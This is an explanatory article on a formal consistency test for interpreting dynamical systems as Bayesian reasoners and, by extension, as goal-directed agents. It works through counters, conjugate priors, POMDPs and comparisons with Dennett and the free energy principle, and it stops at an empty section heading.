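# Interpreting dynamical systems as Bayesian reasoners: a formal test for ascribing beliefs

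## What is the test for reading a physical system as holding beliefs?

A Bayesian interpretation of a physical system is a way of reading its internal states as beliefs. Each state stands for a set of probabilities about something outside the system, and when an incoming signal changes the state, the probabilities must change as the rules of rational belief require. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) gave a mathematical condition for when such a reading is possible. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule, which may involve chance.

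The condition addresses the old question of when it makes sense to describe a system as learning about its environment, and not merely as coupled to it. Wet sand changes when a boot presses into it, and a forecaster revises a forecast after checking the barometer. Both then carry information about what changed them, but people say only that the forecaster has learned something. Virgo and colleagues look for what justifies that description. They leave out goals and actions, which later work took up.

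### From prediction to consistency

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) proposes an answer based on prediction. He describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a believer is just a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance.

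Dennett saw that this criterion might count too many things as believers. Describing a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and as wanting above all to remain there, correctly predicts that it will stay put, but adds no predictive power that the audience lacked before. The criterion is therefore the predictor's success, and a system qualifies "whatever its innards", as Dennett put it in his later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). He did argue that only a richly organised interior could keep such predictions accurate for long, but on this view the interior explains the success and is not the criterion.

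The 2021 paper keeps Dennett's idea that ascribing beliefs is an act of interpretation, but changes what makes the interpretation legitimate. Biehl and Virgo (2022) explain the difference in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. They assume full knowledge of the system's physical dynamics, which they admit is a strong assumption, and check whether one can attach beliefs to its internal physical states without contradicting those dynamics, rather than comparing how well Dennett's stances predict.

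A closer precursor is Simon McGregor's work on "as-if" agency, which concerns what it means to treat a system as an agent while leaving open whether it really is one. In a 2017 paper, McGregor called a system an as-if agent, relative to some formal theory of rationality, if its effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that the theory recommends. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), the 2021 paper added an interpretation of internal states as well as outward behaviour, and a requirement that the interpretation be consistent over time. The beliefs an observer ascribes to the system at one moment must follow from those ascribed a moment earlier and whatever signal arrived in between.

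### Bayes' rule, filtering and Markov kernels

"Follow from" here means Bayes' rule. Suppose that someone picks one of two coins with equal chances and starts tossing it. Each toss gives +1 or -1. Coin A gives +1 with probability 0.75, coin B with probability 0.25. Before the first toss the probability of coin A is 0.5; this is the prior. The probability that the coin is A and the toss gives +1 is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and the probability that it is B and gives +1 is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. So +1 has probability 0.5 overall, and coin A accounts for three quarters of it. After a +1 the probability of coin A is therefore 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75, the posterior. In general, for a hypothesis h and a signal s,

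p(h) p(s|h) = p(s) p(h|s),

where p(s|h) is the probability of s if h is true. Both sides are ways of writing the probability that h is true and s arrives.

Bayesian filtering extends this to a hidden state that changes while the signals come in. Suppose the coin-tosser secretly exchanges the coins after each toss with probability 0.1, the current probability of A is 0.75, and the next toss gives +1. The joint probabilities before the possible exchange are 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for A and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for B. The tosser holds A afterwards if the coin was A and no exchange took place, or if it was B and one did, so the joint probability for A becomes 0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.1 = 0.5125. Dividing by the total probability of a +1, 0.625, gives 0.82, compared with 0.9 if the coins were never exchanged. A filter repeats this calculation at every signal and carries forward only the latest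 probabilities.

The test also uses a Markov kernel, which is a function that assigns to each element of one set a probability distribution over another. For finite sets, it is a table with one row for each starting point, and each row adds up to one. The table for the two coins has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). A kernel resembles a conditional probability, but it is defined for every a, even if a has probability zero or has not been assigned a probability. An ordinary conditional probability p(b|a) is p(a,b) divided by p(a), so it is undefined when p(a) is zero.

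### The consistency equation

The paper defines a *machine* as a set Y of internal states, a set S of inputs, and an update kernel γ, where γ(y'|y,s) is the probability that a machine in state y moves to state y' when it receives input s. This part of the definition does not involve beliefs.

To read the machine as holding beliefs, an observer supplies a set H of hidden states for the beliefs to be about, a *model* κ, and an *interpretation map* ψ. In the model, κ(h',s|h) is the probability that the world, starting in hidden state h, moves to h' while producing input s. The map assigns each machine state y a probability distribution over H, where ψ(h|y) is the degree of belief in h that the observer ascribes to the machine in state y. The hidden states need not physically exist, since they are part of the reading. The model and map together form an interpretation. One machine can have many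 consistent interpretations, so a *reasoner* is defined as a machine together with one chosen consistent interpretation.

An interpretation is consistent if two ways of finding the machine's next belief give the same result. The observer can read off the machine's present belief and update it on the input by Bayes' rule, or let the machine change state under the same input and read off the belief that goes with the new state. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes these as two paths around a square and traces the core of the idea to the engineer Rudolf Kalman's work of 1960.

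In symbols, two auxiliary quantities come first. The belief that the next input will be s and the next hidden state h' is

ψ(s,h'|y) = Σ_h ψ(h|y) κ(h',s|h),

and summing this over h' gives ψ(s|y), the belief that the next input will be s. For finite sets the consistency equation is then:

whenever γ(y'|y,s) > 0, ψ(s,h'|y) = ψ(s|y) ψ(h'|y') for every h'.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the left side is the joint probability of the signal and the hypothesis, calculated from the old state y. On the right, ψ(s|y) corresponds to p(s), the probability of the signal, and ψ(h'|y') takes the place of the posterior p(h'|s). The observer reads this last factor off the machine's new state y' instead of computing it from the prior, so the equation holds only if the machine's physics has taken it to a state to which ψ assigns the correct posterior.

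The opening condition, γ(y'|y,s) > 0, limits the requirement to transitions the machine can make. If several next states are possible, each must correspond to the correct posterior. When ψ(s|y) is zero, both sides of the equation are zero, so it imposes no constraint. This affects which systems pass the test.

The equation becomes simpler when the hidden state never changes. The model then reduces to a kernel φ, where φ(s|h) is the probability of input s under hypothesis h, and the condition becomes

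ψ(h|y) φ(s|h) = ψ(s|y) ψ(h|y'),

again for every h and for every possible move from y to y' on input s. This matches p(h) p(s|h) = p(s) p(h|s) factor by factor. In such a reading, the inputs are independent draws from one unknown but fixed source.

### A machine that counts

The test needs very little machinery. In one of the paper's examples, the machine stores only a whole number k, the number of +1 inputs so far minus the number of -1 inputs. A turnstile counter that adds people entering and subtracts people leaving works the same way.

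An observer can read this counter as trying to decide which of the two coins is producing its inputs: A, which gives +1 with probability 0.75, or B, which gives it with probability 0.25. The interpretation map assigns to state k the following belief in coin A:

ψ(A|k) = 1 / (1 + 3^(-k)).

The belief in coin A is 0.5 at k = 0, 0.75 at k = 1 and 0.9 at k = 2. Negative values of k mirror these around 0.5, so k = -1 gives 0.25. The belief in coin B is 1 minus the belief in coin A.

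When a +1 arrives, the counter moves from k = 1 to k = 2. For coin A, the left side of the equation is the old belief times the probability of +1 under A, or 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. On the right, the believed probability of a +1 is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 and the belief for the new state is 0.9, so their product is also 0.5625. For coin B, the two sides are 0.25 × 0.25 and 0.625 × 0.1, both 0.0625. If a -1 arrives instead, the counter drops to k = 0, and the equation for coin A still holds, since 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 × 0.5.

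The same thing happens at every k. In state k, the odds on A against B are 3^k to 1. A +1 is three times as likely under A as under B, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, and the counter moves to k + 1, where the odds are 3^(k+1) to 1. A -1 divides the odds by three and moves the counter to k - 1.

Some readings of the counter fail the test. Suppose that the observer keeps the same beliefs but changes the model, so that the tosser exchanges the coins with probability 0.1 after each toss. The test now fails at the step from k = 1 to k = 2, where 0.5125 would have to equal 0.625 × 0.9, or 0.5625. The counter does not record the order of its inputs. Order is irrelevant while the coin stays the same, but when the coins can be exchanged, a recent toss is better evidence than an old one. A filter that starts at 0.5 and receives +1 and then -1 ends at 0.45, while the counter returns to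 zero, where the map still assigns 0.5.

The success of the original reading is an example of conjugacy, a property statisticians have long used. A family of distributions is conjugate if updating any member on new data gives another member, so one can update a few parameters instead of recalculating the whole distribution. The standard example is a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1. Beta distributions, which have two parameters, describe the possible beliefs about the bias. Each head adds one to the first parameter and each tail adds one to the second, so the sequence head, tail, tail, tail changes Beta(1,1), which treats all biases alike, to Beta(2,4). Textbooks described conjugacy loosely, and Jacobs (2017), in *A Channel-Based Perspective on Conjugate Priors*, gave it an exact definition as an equation between kernels.

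Virgo and colleagues use that equation in reverse. They start with the update rule, supplied by physics, and ask which beliefs and which model would make it correct, whereas a statistician starts with beliefs and a model and looks for a rule to update the parameters. Their condition is the same equation as Jacobs's when the hidden state never changes and the machine is deterministic, meaning that its state and input fix its next state.

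### Correct over any number of steps

The consistency equation concerns a single input, but Virgo and colleagues proved that a deterministic machine that satisfies it at each step also updates correctly over longer sequences. If the machine starts in state y and receives any sequence of inputs to which the ascribed beliefs give a positive probability, the belief ascribed to its final state is exactly the one obtained by taking the initial belief ψ(h|y), running the model forward, and conditioning on the whole sequence at once.

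The argument applies the consistency equation repeatedly. Let y1 be the state after input s1, and y2 the state after the next input, s2. The equation splits the joint belief about s1 and the next hidden state into ψ(s1|y) times ψ(h1|y1). The second factor now contains everything the first input revealed about the hidden state, and it serves as the prior for the next step. Splitting again gives ψ(s1|y) ψ(s2|y1) ψ(h2|y2), and so on. After n inputs, the joint belief is a product of n one-step predictions and a single belief about the hidden state. The predictions multiply to the probability of the entire input sequence, so dividing by them leaves the posterior, which is the belief attached to the final state. The argument needs the machine to be deterministic so that the starting state and the inputs determine which states it passes through. The authors expect the result to hold for machines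 with random updates too, but their proof does not cover them.

This is easy to check with the counter. From k = 0, the inputs +1, +1, -1, +1 lead to k = 2 and a belief of 0.9 in coin A. The one-step predicted probabilities of these inputs are 0.5, 0.625, 0.3 and 0.625, and their product is about 0.0586. The whole sequence has probability 0.75³ × 0.25 ≈ 0.1055 under coin A and 0.25³ × 0.75 ≈ 0.0117 under coin B. Averaging the two with equal weights also gives 0.0586, and their ratio is nine to one, which is a belief of 0.9 in A.

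### Consistent beliefs can be false

None of these calculations used the source of the inputs. The test refers to the machine's states, inputs and update kernel. The model κ is part of the observer's interpretation and need not resemble the machine's actual surroundings.

If the counter's inputs come from a fair coin, +1 will eventually be five ahead, and at k = 5 the belief in coin A is 243/244, or more than 99 per cent. Every update was correct given the model, but the conclusion is wrong because a fair coin was not among the hypotheses. If the inputs instead strictly alternate, +1, -1, +1, -1, the state moves between 0 and 1 forever. Each time it reaches 1, the believed probability that the next input is -1 is 0.375, although -1 always follows. The tosses are independent under the model, so no amount of evidence can make the ascribed beliefs reflect the pattern.

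Virgo and colleagues wanted their test to allow for false beliefs. A system that reasons correctly in one environment might find itself in another where the same inferences no longer hold, and it would be odd to conclude that it had stopped reasoning. Their approach differs from that of Dennett, whose fundamental rule is to ascribe to a system the beliefs it ought to have. From this he derives a more specific rule, which is to ascribe the truths that the system's experience has made available and that matter to its interests. On that rule, believers mostly believe truths, and a false belief needs a special explanation. The test also differs from the free energy principle, a body of theory from neuroscience that treats internal states as encoding beliefs. Biehl and Virgo point out that, in the principle's original form, the model comes from the dynamics of the actual environment and so cannot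 differ from it. Under the consistency equation, the model can be true or false, and nobody can tell from the machine alone whether the ascribed beliefs are accurate.

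## Which systems pass the test, and what does passing show?

Whether a machine passes the test depends on which transitions between its states are possible, not on how probable they are. The consistency equation, ψ(s,h'|y) = ψ(s|y) ψ(h'|y'), must hold for every transition with γ(y'|y,s) > 0, so one that happens once in a billion steps matters as much as one that happens every time. Virgo and colleagues showed this for discrete sets of states, and they expect something similar to hold for continuous ones.

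### Noise

Suppose that every state can follow every state under every input. Choose any starting state y. The ascribed probabilities of the next input add up to one, so at least one input s has a positive probability ψ(s|y). Dividing the equation by it gives

ψ(h'|y') = ψ(s,h'|y) / ψ(s|y).

The right side does not contain y', which can be any state of the machine, so all states must carry the same belief. Such a machine has only trivial interpretations, in which the ascribed belief never changes. The argument uses a single starting state, so the same result holds for any machine with at least one state from which any state can follow, whatever the input.

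Much milder noise can also invalidate a reading. Suppose that the difference counter, which stores the number of +1 inputs minus the number of -1 inputs, occasionally misses an input and keeps its current state. At k = 1, a +1 can now lead to either 2 or 1, so both states would have to carry the posterior. Under the two-coin reading, the posterior is 0.9, but state 1 carries 0.75. More generally, if a reading gives both inputs some probability in every state, k and k + 1 must carry the same belief for every k, so the reading is trivial.

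This is awkward for physical systems, because heat alone gives most devices some tiny chance of jumping from one state to another. If a description includes every jump that physics allows, few real devices have a non-trivial exact reading. However, an interpretation map can assign one belief to many states, which Biehl and Virgo describe as a built-in form of coarse-graining, so noise that only moves the machine among states with the same belief is harmless. For example, an enormous number of microscopic arrangements of a memory chip all count as storing a 1. Movement among these arrangements doesn't invalidate the reading, but a chance of flipping to 0 does. An observer can leave the flips out of the description, but the reading then applies to an idealised chip.

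### A counter with a ceiling

A system without noise can also fail the test. Suppose the difference counter works perfectly but cannot go above 2, so a +1 arriving at k = 2 leaves it there. Under the interpretation with coins of bias 0.75 and 0.25, the belief in coin A at k = 2 is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Another +1 should triple the odds to 27 to 1, a belief of about 0.96, but the state doesn't change, so the belief stays at 0.9. The equation therefore fails for coin A, because the left side is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and the right side is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

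Raising the ceiling only delays the failure. At any ceiling, a +1 leaves the belief unchanged, which is consistent with Bayes' rule only if every coin not yet ruled out gives +1 the same probability.

The capped counter has other interpretations. In one, the hidden state is the water level in a very deep tank that overflows at level 2. A +1 means someone pours in a bucket, a -1 means someone draws one out, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The interpretation map assigns to state k complete certainty that the level is k. If a +1 arrives when the level is 2, the extra water spills, and both the level and the counter stay at 2. Both sides of the equation are 0.5 for the correct level and zero for all others.

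The same construction works for every deterministic machine. The hidden world is a copy of the machine, with inputs arriving at any fixed probabilities, and each state of the machine is interpreted as certainty that the copy is in the same state. This interpretation is consistent, and it is nontrivial if the machine has at least two states. The ascribed beliefs change as the hidden world changes, but they are always certain.

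### Inputs that the ascribed belief excludes

The test also lets a machine move to any state after a *subjectively impossible* input, which is one that has probability zero under the belief ascribed to the machine's current state. Such an input can still arrive because the belief may be wrong, and the equation doesn't constrain the transition that follows.

Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that has three states, y0, y1 and y2, and two inputs, s1 and s2. The hidden state is either h1 or h2 and never changes. In the model, h1 always produces s1 and h2 always produces s2, so one input is enough to identify the hidden state. State y0 stands for even odds, y1 for certainty of h1, and y2 for certainty of h2.

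From y0, input s1 takes the machine to y1 and input s2 takes it to y2. For h1 and input s1, the equation becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 × 1. Once in y1, the machine stays there as long as s1 keeps arriving. If s2 arrives instead, which the ascribed belief had excluded, the machine moves at random. It still passes the test, because the equation imposes no constraint in that case.

Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after an event of probability zero, so "Interpreting dynamical systems as Bayesian reasoners" makes the weakest assumption available and allows any belief. The paper compares this to logic, where any proposition follows from a contradiction. It also mentions stricter alternatives, such as leaving the belief undefined after an impossible input, adding conditions to keep it meaningful, or accepting only models in which such inputs never occur. Each would give a slightly different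 notion of interpretation, and the paper leaves them for later work.

The leniency allows some strange interpretations. For instance, the capped counter passes if the ceiling stands for certainty that every input is +1 and every lower state stands for certainty that every input is -1. A -1 arriving at the ceiling then turns the first certainty into the second, which the equation permits because the input was subjectively impossible.

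### One state, many beliefs

Even without such tricks, a machine that passes the test usually has many consistent readings. The ordinary difference counter, with no ceiling, has one for any pair of coins whose probabilities of +1 are p and 1 - p. A +1 multiplies the odds on coin A by p/(1 - p), and a -1 divides them by the same factor. If the odds are even at k = 0, the belief in coin A at k = 2 is 0.69 for p = 0.6, 0.9 for p = 0.75, and 0.99 for p = 0.9.

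The starting odds are also a free choice. If p is 0.75 and the odds at k = 0 are nine to one against coin A, then k = 2 means complete indecision. Nothing in the counter favours one reading over another.

The counter does rule out some pairs of coins. Suppose coin A gives +1 with probability 0.75 and coin B with probability 0.5. A +1 multiplies the odds on A by 1.5 and a -1 halves them, so one of each leaves the odds at three quarters of their original value, but returns the counter to where it started. Since opposite inputs cancel in the counter, they must also cancel as evidence, which happens for two different coins only if their probabilities of +1 add up to one.

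A machine that stores more about its past inputs can be interpreted in more ways. Virgo and colleagues describe one that counts +1 and -1 inputs separately. Its state is a pair (i,j) of positive whole numbers. A +1 adds one to i and a -1 adds one to j, so a machine that starts at (1,1) is at (3,1) after two +1 inputs.

One can read this machine as estimating the bias of a single coin. The hidden state h is the coin's probability of giving +1, which may be any number between 0 and 1, so the model is φ(+1|h) = h and φ(-1|h) = 1 - h. The belief in state (i,j) is the Beta distribution with parameters i and j, whose density is

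ψ(h|i,j) = h^(i-1) (1 - h)^(j-1) / B(i,j),

where B(i,j) is the constant that makes the total probability one. After a +1, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by h. The power of h goes up by one and the power of 1 - h stays the same, which is the shape of the density for (i+1,j), the state the machine has moved to. The constants also agree, because the believed probability of a +1 is i/(i+j), which equals B(i+1,j)/B(i,j). A -1 works in the same way with j.

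This is the conjugate prior for a coin, with the machine's states as its parameters. Any other conjugate prior also gives a machine that passes the test. *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) treats the Kalman filter in the same terms. This filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, stores only the parameters of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and its update rule turns them into the parameters of the correct posterior.

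The two-count machine has a second kind of reading, which comes from the difference counter. Updating i and j for an input and then subtracting gives the same number as subtracting first and then updating the difference. So every consistent reading of the difference counter gives a consistent reading of the two-count machine, in which the belief for counts i and j is the one the difference counter has for i - j.

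The Beta reading and the inherited two-coin reading can give different probabilities that +1 comes next. In state (3,1), the Beta reading gives 0.75. The difference between the two numbers in the state is 2, so the two-coin reading, with coins of bias 0.75 and 0.25, gives coin A a probability of 0.9 and the next +1 a probability of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. In state (200,198), the difference is still 2, so the two-coin prediction is still 0.70, but the Beta prediction is about 0.50.

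### Is the test too easy to pass?

A sceptic can object that passing the test shows very little about a system. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, and every deterministic machine with more than one state can also be interpreted as tracking a copy of itself. Having a consistent interpretation therefore hardly distinguishes a brain from a simple machine such as a turnstile. McGregor and colleagues call the conditions for such an interpretation "relatively weak, at least in formal terms", and they consider non-uniqueness an important feature of the "as-if" approach.

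Virgo and colleagues accept that choosing a reading is up to the observer, and no study of the machine's internal dynamics can settle which consistent reading is correct. But whether a reading is consistent depends on the update kernel, which one can in principle measure. In their 2025 paper on good regulators, they add that an optional interpretation still depends on patterns in how the system behaves, and they count those patterns as "real" features of the system.

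This reply works for particular readings. The claim that a machine can be read as deciding between coins of bias 0.75 and 0.25 can be false, and it is false of the capped counter. The reply works less well for the general claim that a system can be read as a reasoner of some kind, because that claim is nearly always true of deterministic machines.

The 2021 paper also suggests, in a footnote, that facts outside the machine might favour one reading, such as a discovery that a designer intended it or that evolution selected for it. For example, the owner of a turnstile counter wants to know how many people are in the building, so the natural reading is that the counter is certain of that number, not that it has a belief about coins. This is the same kind of reading as the one in which a machine tracks a copy of itself, so the form of such readings is not enough reason to dismiss them as empty.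 But the evidence for the turnstile reading comes from the device's history, and the consistency equation provides only the list of candidate readings.

McGregor and colleagues report the same gap in their own later framework, which ascribes goals together with beliefs. The framework determines which attributions are consistent but cannot rank them as better, more natural or more useful. They call such a ranking a crucial missing component, because Dennett holds that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that considering the limits on a system's memory and other resources would help fill the gap, but they have only begun to work on this.

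### Comparison with the free energy principle

The free energy principle, associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses a system's environment to select an interpretation of the system. It distinguishes the system's internal states, the external states, and a boundary between them called a Markov blanket. The internal states encode beliefs about the external ones, and the system behaves as if it were minimising free energy, a quantity that sets an upper limit on how improbable its states are. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022) write in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that the principle states that "any dynamical system can be interpreted as performing Bayesian inference" about its surroundings.

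Virgo and colleagues found close matches in this literature for the parts of their own definition. The machine is the internal states, with sensory states as inputs. The model is the probability of each sensory state given the external state. For each sensory state, the interpretation map pairs the average internal state with the average external state. An internal state then stands for a Gaussian distribution centred on the external state paired with it.

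All these averages and probabilities come from the stationary distribution of the system and its environment together, which is a set of probabilities for their joint states that stays the same over time. The consistency equation uses only the machine, so it doesn't require a stationary distribution. For example, if the difference counter's inputs are coin tosses, its typical distance from zero keeps growing, so it has no stationary distribution. The counter still has many consistent readings, but this construction can't be applied to it.

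The principle offers a way to choose among interpretations. McGregor and colleagues observe that work on it tends to seek a single, privileged belief state for each system, whereas they consider all possible ones. The 2021 paper suggests that an important idea behind the principle may be that the best model is the one closest to the true environment. This idea could be used to rank interpretations. If a counter's inputs really come from one of two coins with biases 0.6 and 0.4, the interpretation with p = 0.6 would rank highest. However, applying this rule requires knowing the environment, and a system in unfamiliar surroundings would no longer count as reasoning correctly from a wrong model.

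Later work on the free energy principle has qualified both contrasts. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a version of the principle about states, which assumes a steady state, from a more general version about whole paths through time, which does not. However, *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) still uses a steady-state density to derive its map from internal states to beliefs. It also notes that the map is not unique, because different ways of encoding beliefs correspond to different schemes of inference.

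The exact relation between the two approaches remains unknown. In 2021, Virgo and colleagues could not say whether the principle amounts to a consistency equation of its own. In 2025, they wrote that their work came partly from trying to remove the approximations and technical assumptions from Friston's version, but that they still did not know whether their result was precisely related to it.

Friston and his collaborators do not seem to have answered the 2021 paper directly. In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) replied to an earlier technical critique by Biehl and others, and discussed the distinction between exact and approximate inference. The closest response may be a 2022 comment by Thomas Parr, which Biehl and Virgo cite as an example of choosing the model independently of the actual environment, in a setting closer to the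 original principle.

The main obstacle to joining the two approaches is probably that one deals with approximate inference and the other with exact inference. The free energy principle concerns noisy systems that approximate Bayes' rule, whereas a machine that deviates even slightly from the rule fails to satisfy the consistency equation. Virgo and colleagues expected in 2021 that approximate filtering would have a consistency equation too, but Biehl and Virgo left approximate updating out of their extension a year later.

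More recent papers from the group replace probabilities with possibilities. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), a belief only separates what can be the case from what cannot. The 2025 paper on good regulators also lets a machine forget, so its new belief may leave open more possibilities than the evidence does. This allows vague beliefs, but possibilities carry no weights, so a glitch that happens once in a billion steps counts the same as a routine transition. None of these papers offers a measure of how close a noisy machine comes to satisfying the equation.

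## Can the test cover systems that act and have goals?

Biehl and Virgo extended the test to machines with outputs, which an observer can read as actions toward a goal. They took their account of goals from a standard problem in operations research and artificial intelligence, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A doctor faces such a problem when choosing treatments for a disease that can be observed only through its symptoms.

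A POMDP has hidden states H, actions A and inputs S. Its model, κ(h',s|h,a), is the probability that the world moves from h to h' and produces input s when the decision-maker takes action a. A reward function r(h,a) scores taking action a in hidden state h. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor below 1, such as 0.9.

The decision-maker cannot see the hidden state, but a Bayesian filter condenses everything relevant in past inputs and actions into one current belief. The solution is therefore a policy π*, a function from beliefs to actions. The best action is not always the one with the highest expected reward now, because actions also change the hidden state and affect what the decision-maker learns. The value V(b) of holding belief b takes this into account:

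V(b) = max over a of [ Σ_h b(h) r(h,a) + d Σ_s p(s|b,a) V(b_{a,s}) ].

Here d is the discount factor, p(s|b,a) is the probability of input s, and b_{a,s} is the belief after action a and input s. The policy π* picks the action that achieves the maximum.

### Two conditions for an agent

Let ω(y) be the action that a machine outputs in state y. To read the machine as solving a POMDP, an observer needs an interpretation map ψ that meets two conditions:

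- **Beliefs:** ψ satisfies the consistency equation with the machine's own action inserted into the model, so that ψ(s,h'|y) = Σ_h ψ(h|y) κ(h',s|h,ω(y)).
- **Actions:** ω(y) = π*(ψ(y)) for every state y.

The action condition requires each output to be the best one for the belief ascribed at that moment. Biehl and Virgo propose the term "agent" for a machine together with such a POMDP.

The goal is part of the interpretation, as are the hidden states. The machine never observes a reward, unlike a system trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behaviour to a reward signal. Its actions need to be optimal only under the ascribed model, so they may work badly in its real surroundings. Even a machine with no outputs can meet the belief condition under a model in which its internal states influence the hidden state, though such "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

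### Sondik's example

Biehl and Virgo take their example from Sondik (1978), *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. The example has two hidden states, two actions and two inputs. Hansen describes it as a marketing problem in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*. A company chooses between marketing a luxury version of its product and a standard one. It can see whether consumers buy the product, but not whether they prefer its brand.

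The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which the interpretation map turns into the probability of hidden state 1. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

At m = 0, the ascribed belief is that the hidden state is certainly 2, and the machine outputs action 1. Under the model, the next hidden state is then equally likely to be 1 or 2. Input 1 has probability 0.2 if the next hidden state is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2, so the joint probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, and the posterior for hidden state 1 is 0.25. For input 2, the joint probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so the posterior is 0.67. The machine's update rule for small m gives the same values. Input 1 takes the machine to 15/(6m + 20) - 1/2, which is 0.25 at m = 0, and input 2 takes it to 2 + 20/(3m - 15), which is 0.67. Both new states are above 0.1188, so the next output is action 2.

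To check the actions, one has to read the printed rewards as costs, which fits Sondik's paper, since it is about discounted costs. Action 1 then costs 4 in hidden state 1 and -4 (a gain of 4) in hidden state 2, while action 2 costs 0 and -3. The expected immediate cost is 8m - 4 for action 1 and 3m - 3 for action 2, so action 1 has the lower immediate cost when m is below 0.2. Accounting for later costs lowers this switching point. If the numbers were rewards, as Biehl and Virgo label them, the policy would be backwards, because at m = 1 the machine would choose action 2, whose reward is 0, over action 1, whose reward is 4.

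The printed probabilities also seem to contain a slip. In Hansen's version, action 1 leaves hidden state 1 unchanged with probability 0.8, and the first input then has probability 0.8 in that state. Biehl and Virgo print 0.2 in both places. With costs and a discount factor of 0.9, the best switching point is near 0.119 under Hansen's probabilities but near 0.164 under the printed ones. The printed machine therefore meets the belief condition everywhere but chooses the wrong action between 0.1188 and 0.164. It can reach this range because input 2 takes it from 0.67 to 0.127. Using Hansen's probabilities and changing the update rule to match fixes the example, and state 0 then leads to 0.57 and 0.33.

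This doesn't affect the definition, and there is a simpler proof that machines of this kind exist. For any POMDP with an optimal policy π*, one can build a machine whose states are the beliefs themselves, updated by Bayes' rule, and whose outputs are the actions that π* selects.

### Readings based on behaviour alone

Biehl and Virgo's conditions refer to a machine's internal states. McGregor and colleagues leave out internal states and ask which goals and beliefs fit a system's outward behaviour. This brings them closer to Dennett's intentional stance. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), gives the definitions and proofs.

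A *transducer* describes a system's behaviour by giving a probability distribution over its next output, together with a new transducer for each output it may give and each input it may receive. Two devices with different mechanisms but identical responses have the same transducer, so any interpretation of one also applies to the other.

The observer then imagines a *teleo-environment*, which receives the system's actions and returns inputs. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", that the system does not receive. A system is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other system has a higher probability of at least one success. The teleo-environment represents both the beliefs and the goal that the observer ascribes to the system, and it can differ from the system's real surroundings.

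Every system has at least a trivial reading under this definition. If success never occurs whatever a system does, all systems do equally well, so all are optimal. An observer might therefore ask for a teleo-environment that *specifies* the system's behaviour, meaning that no other behaviour is optimal. McGregor and colleagues proved that a system has such a reading if and only if it is deterministic.

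One direction of the proof uses averages. A system that acts at random is a mixture of deterministic systems, and its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs. If that average is as high as possible, every system in the mixture must match it, so the random system is not the only optimum.

For the other direction, any deterministic system can be given an environment in which its actual behaviour is uniquely optimal. The environment sends inputs at random, with every input possible at every step. It gives an even chance of success at each step until the system departs from that behaviour, and no chance afterwards. Any departure that could occur therefore lowers the probability of success.

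Any deterministic behaviour is the unique best way to pursue some goal, so agents have no distinctive way of behaving that would let an observer pick them out. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". They admit that the goal in the proof, which amounts to acting exactly as the system does act, will rarely if ever help to explain anything.

This difficulty remains even when an observer looks inside the machine. The observer can start from the reading in which a deterministic machine tracks a copy of itself, and set the reward to 1 for the action the machine outputs in each state and 0 for every other action. The machine's output is then always the best action, so Biehl and Virgo's conditions hold. An observer can therefore find a goal that fits any given deterministic machine, just as they can find beliefs that fit it.

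### When goals affect the updating of beliefs

The behavioural approach also changes what counts as a consistent update. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, the first step has a 0.9 probability of bringing success and leading to environment X. Otherwise, it brings no success and leads to environment Y. The system's inputs do not distinguish X from Y. In X, action A would bring a further success, while in Y only action B would bring success.

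Since one success is enough, the best choice is B, which raises the total probability of success from 0.9 to 1. But ordinary Bayesian filtering would leave the system with a belief of 0.9 in X, and a system that started afresh from that belief would choose A. For B to be optimal under the ascribed belief, the update must assume that no success has occurred yet, even though one probably has.

McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*. They proved that if a system is optimal for a teleo-environment, its later behaviour is optimal for the teleo-environment updated in this way. The observer can instead use ordinary filtering if they redefine the teleo-environment so that success can occur only once. This doesn't change any system's probability of succeeding.

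Neither result holds for every system with limited resources. For example, a driver may need to take the second exit on a motorway but be unable to remember whether the first has gone by. Always exiting or never exiting is sure to fail. Exiting with probability 0.5 at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time, the best a driver without memory can do. McGregor and colleagues analyse a version of this problem in which the only optimal memoryless behaviour is random and no ascribed state of mind updates by value-laden filtering. They give a condition on the class of permitted systems that guarantees this kind of updating, but memory limits can violate it.

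### From successful regulation to a model

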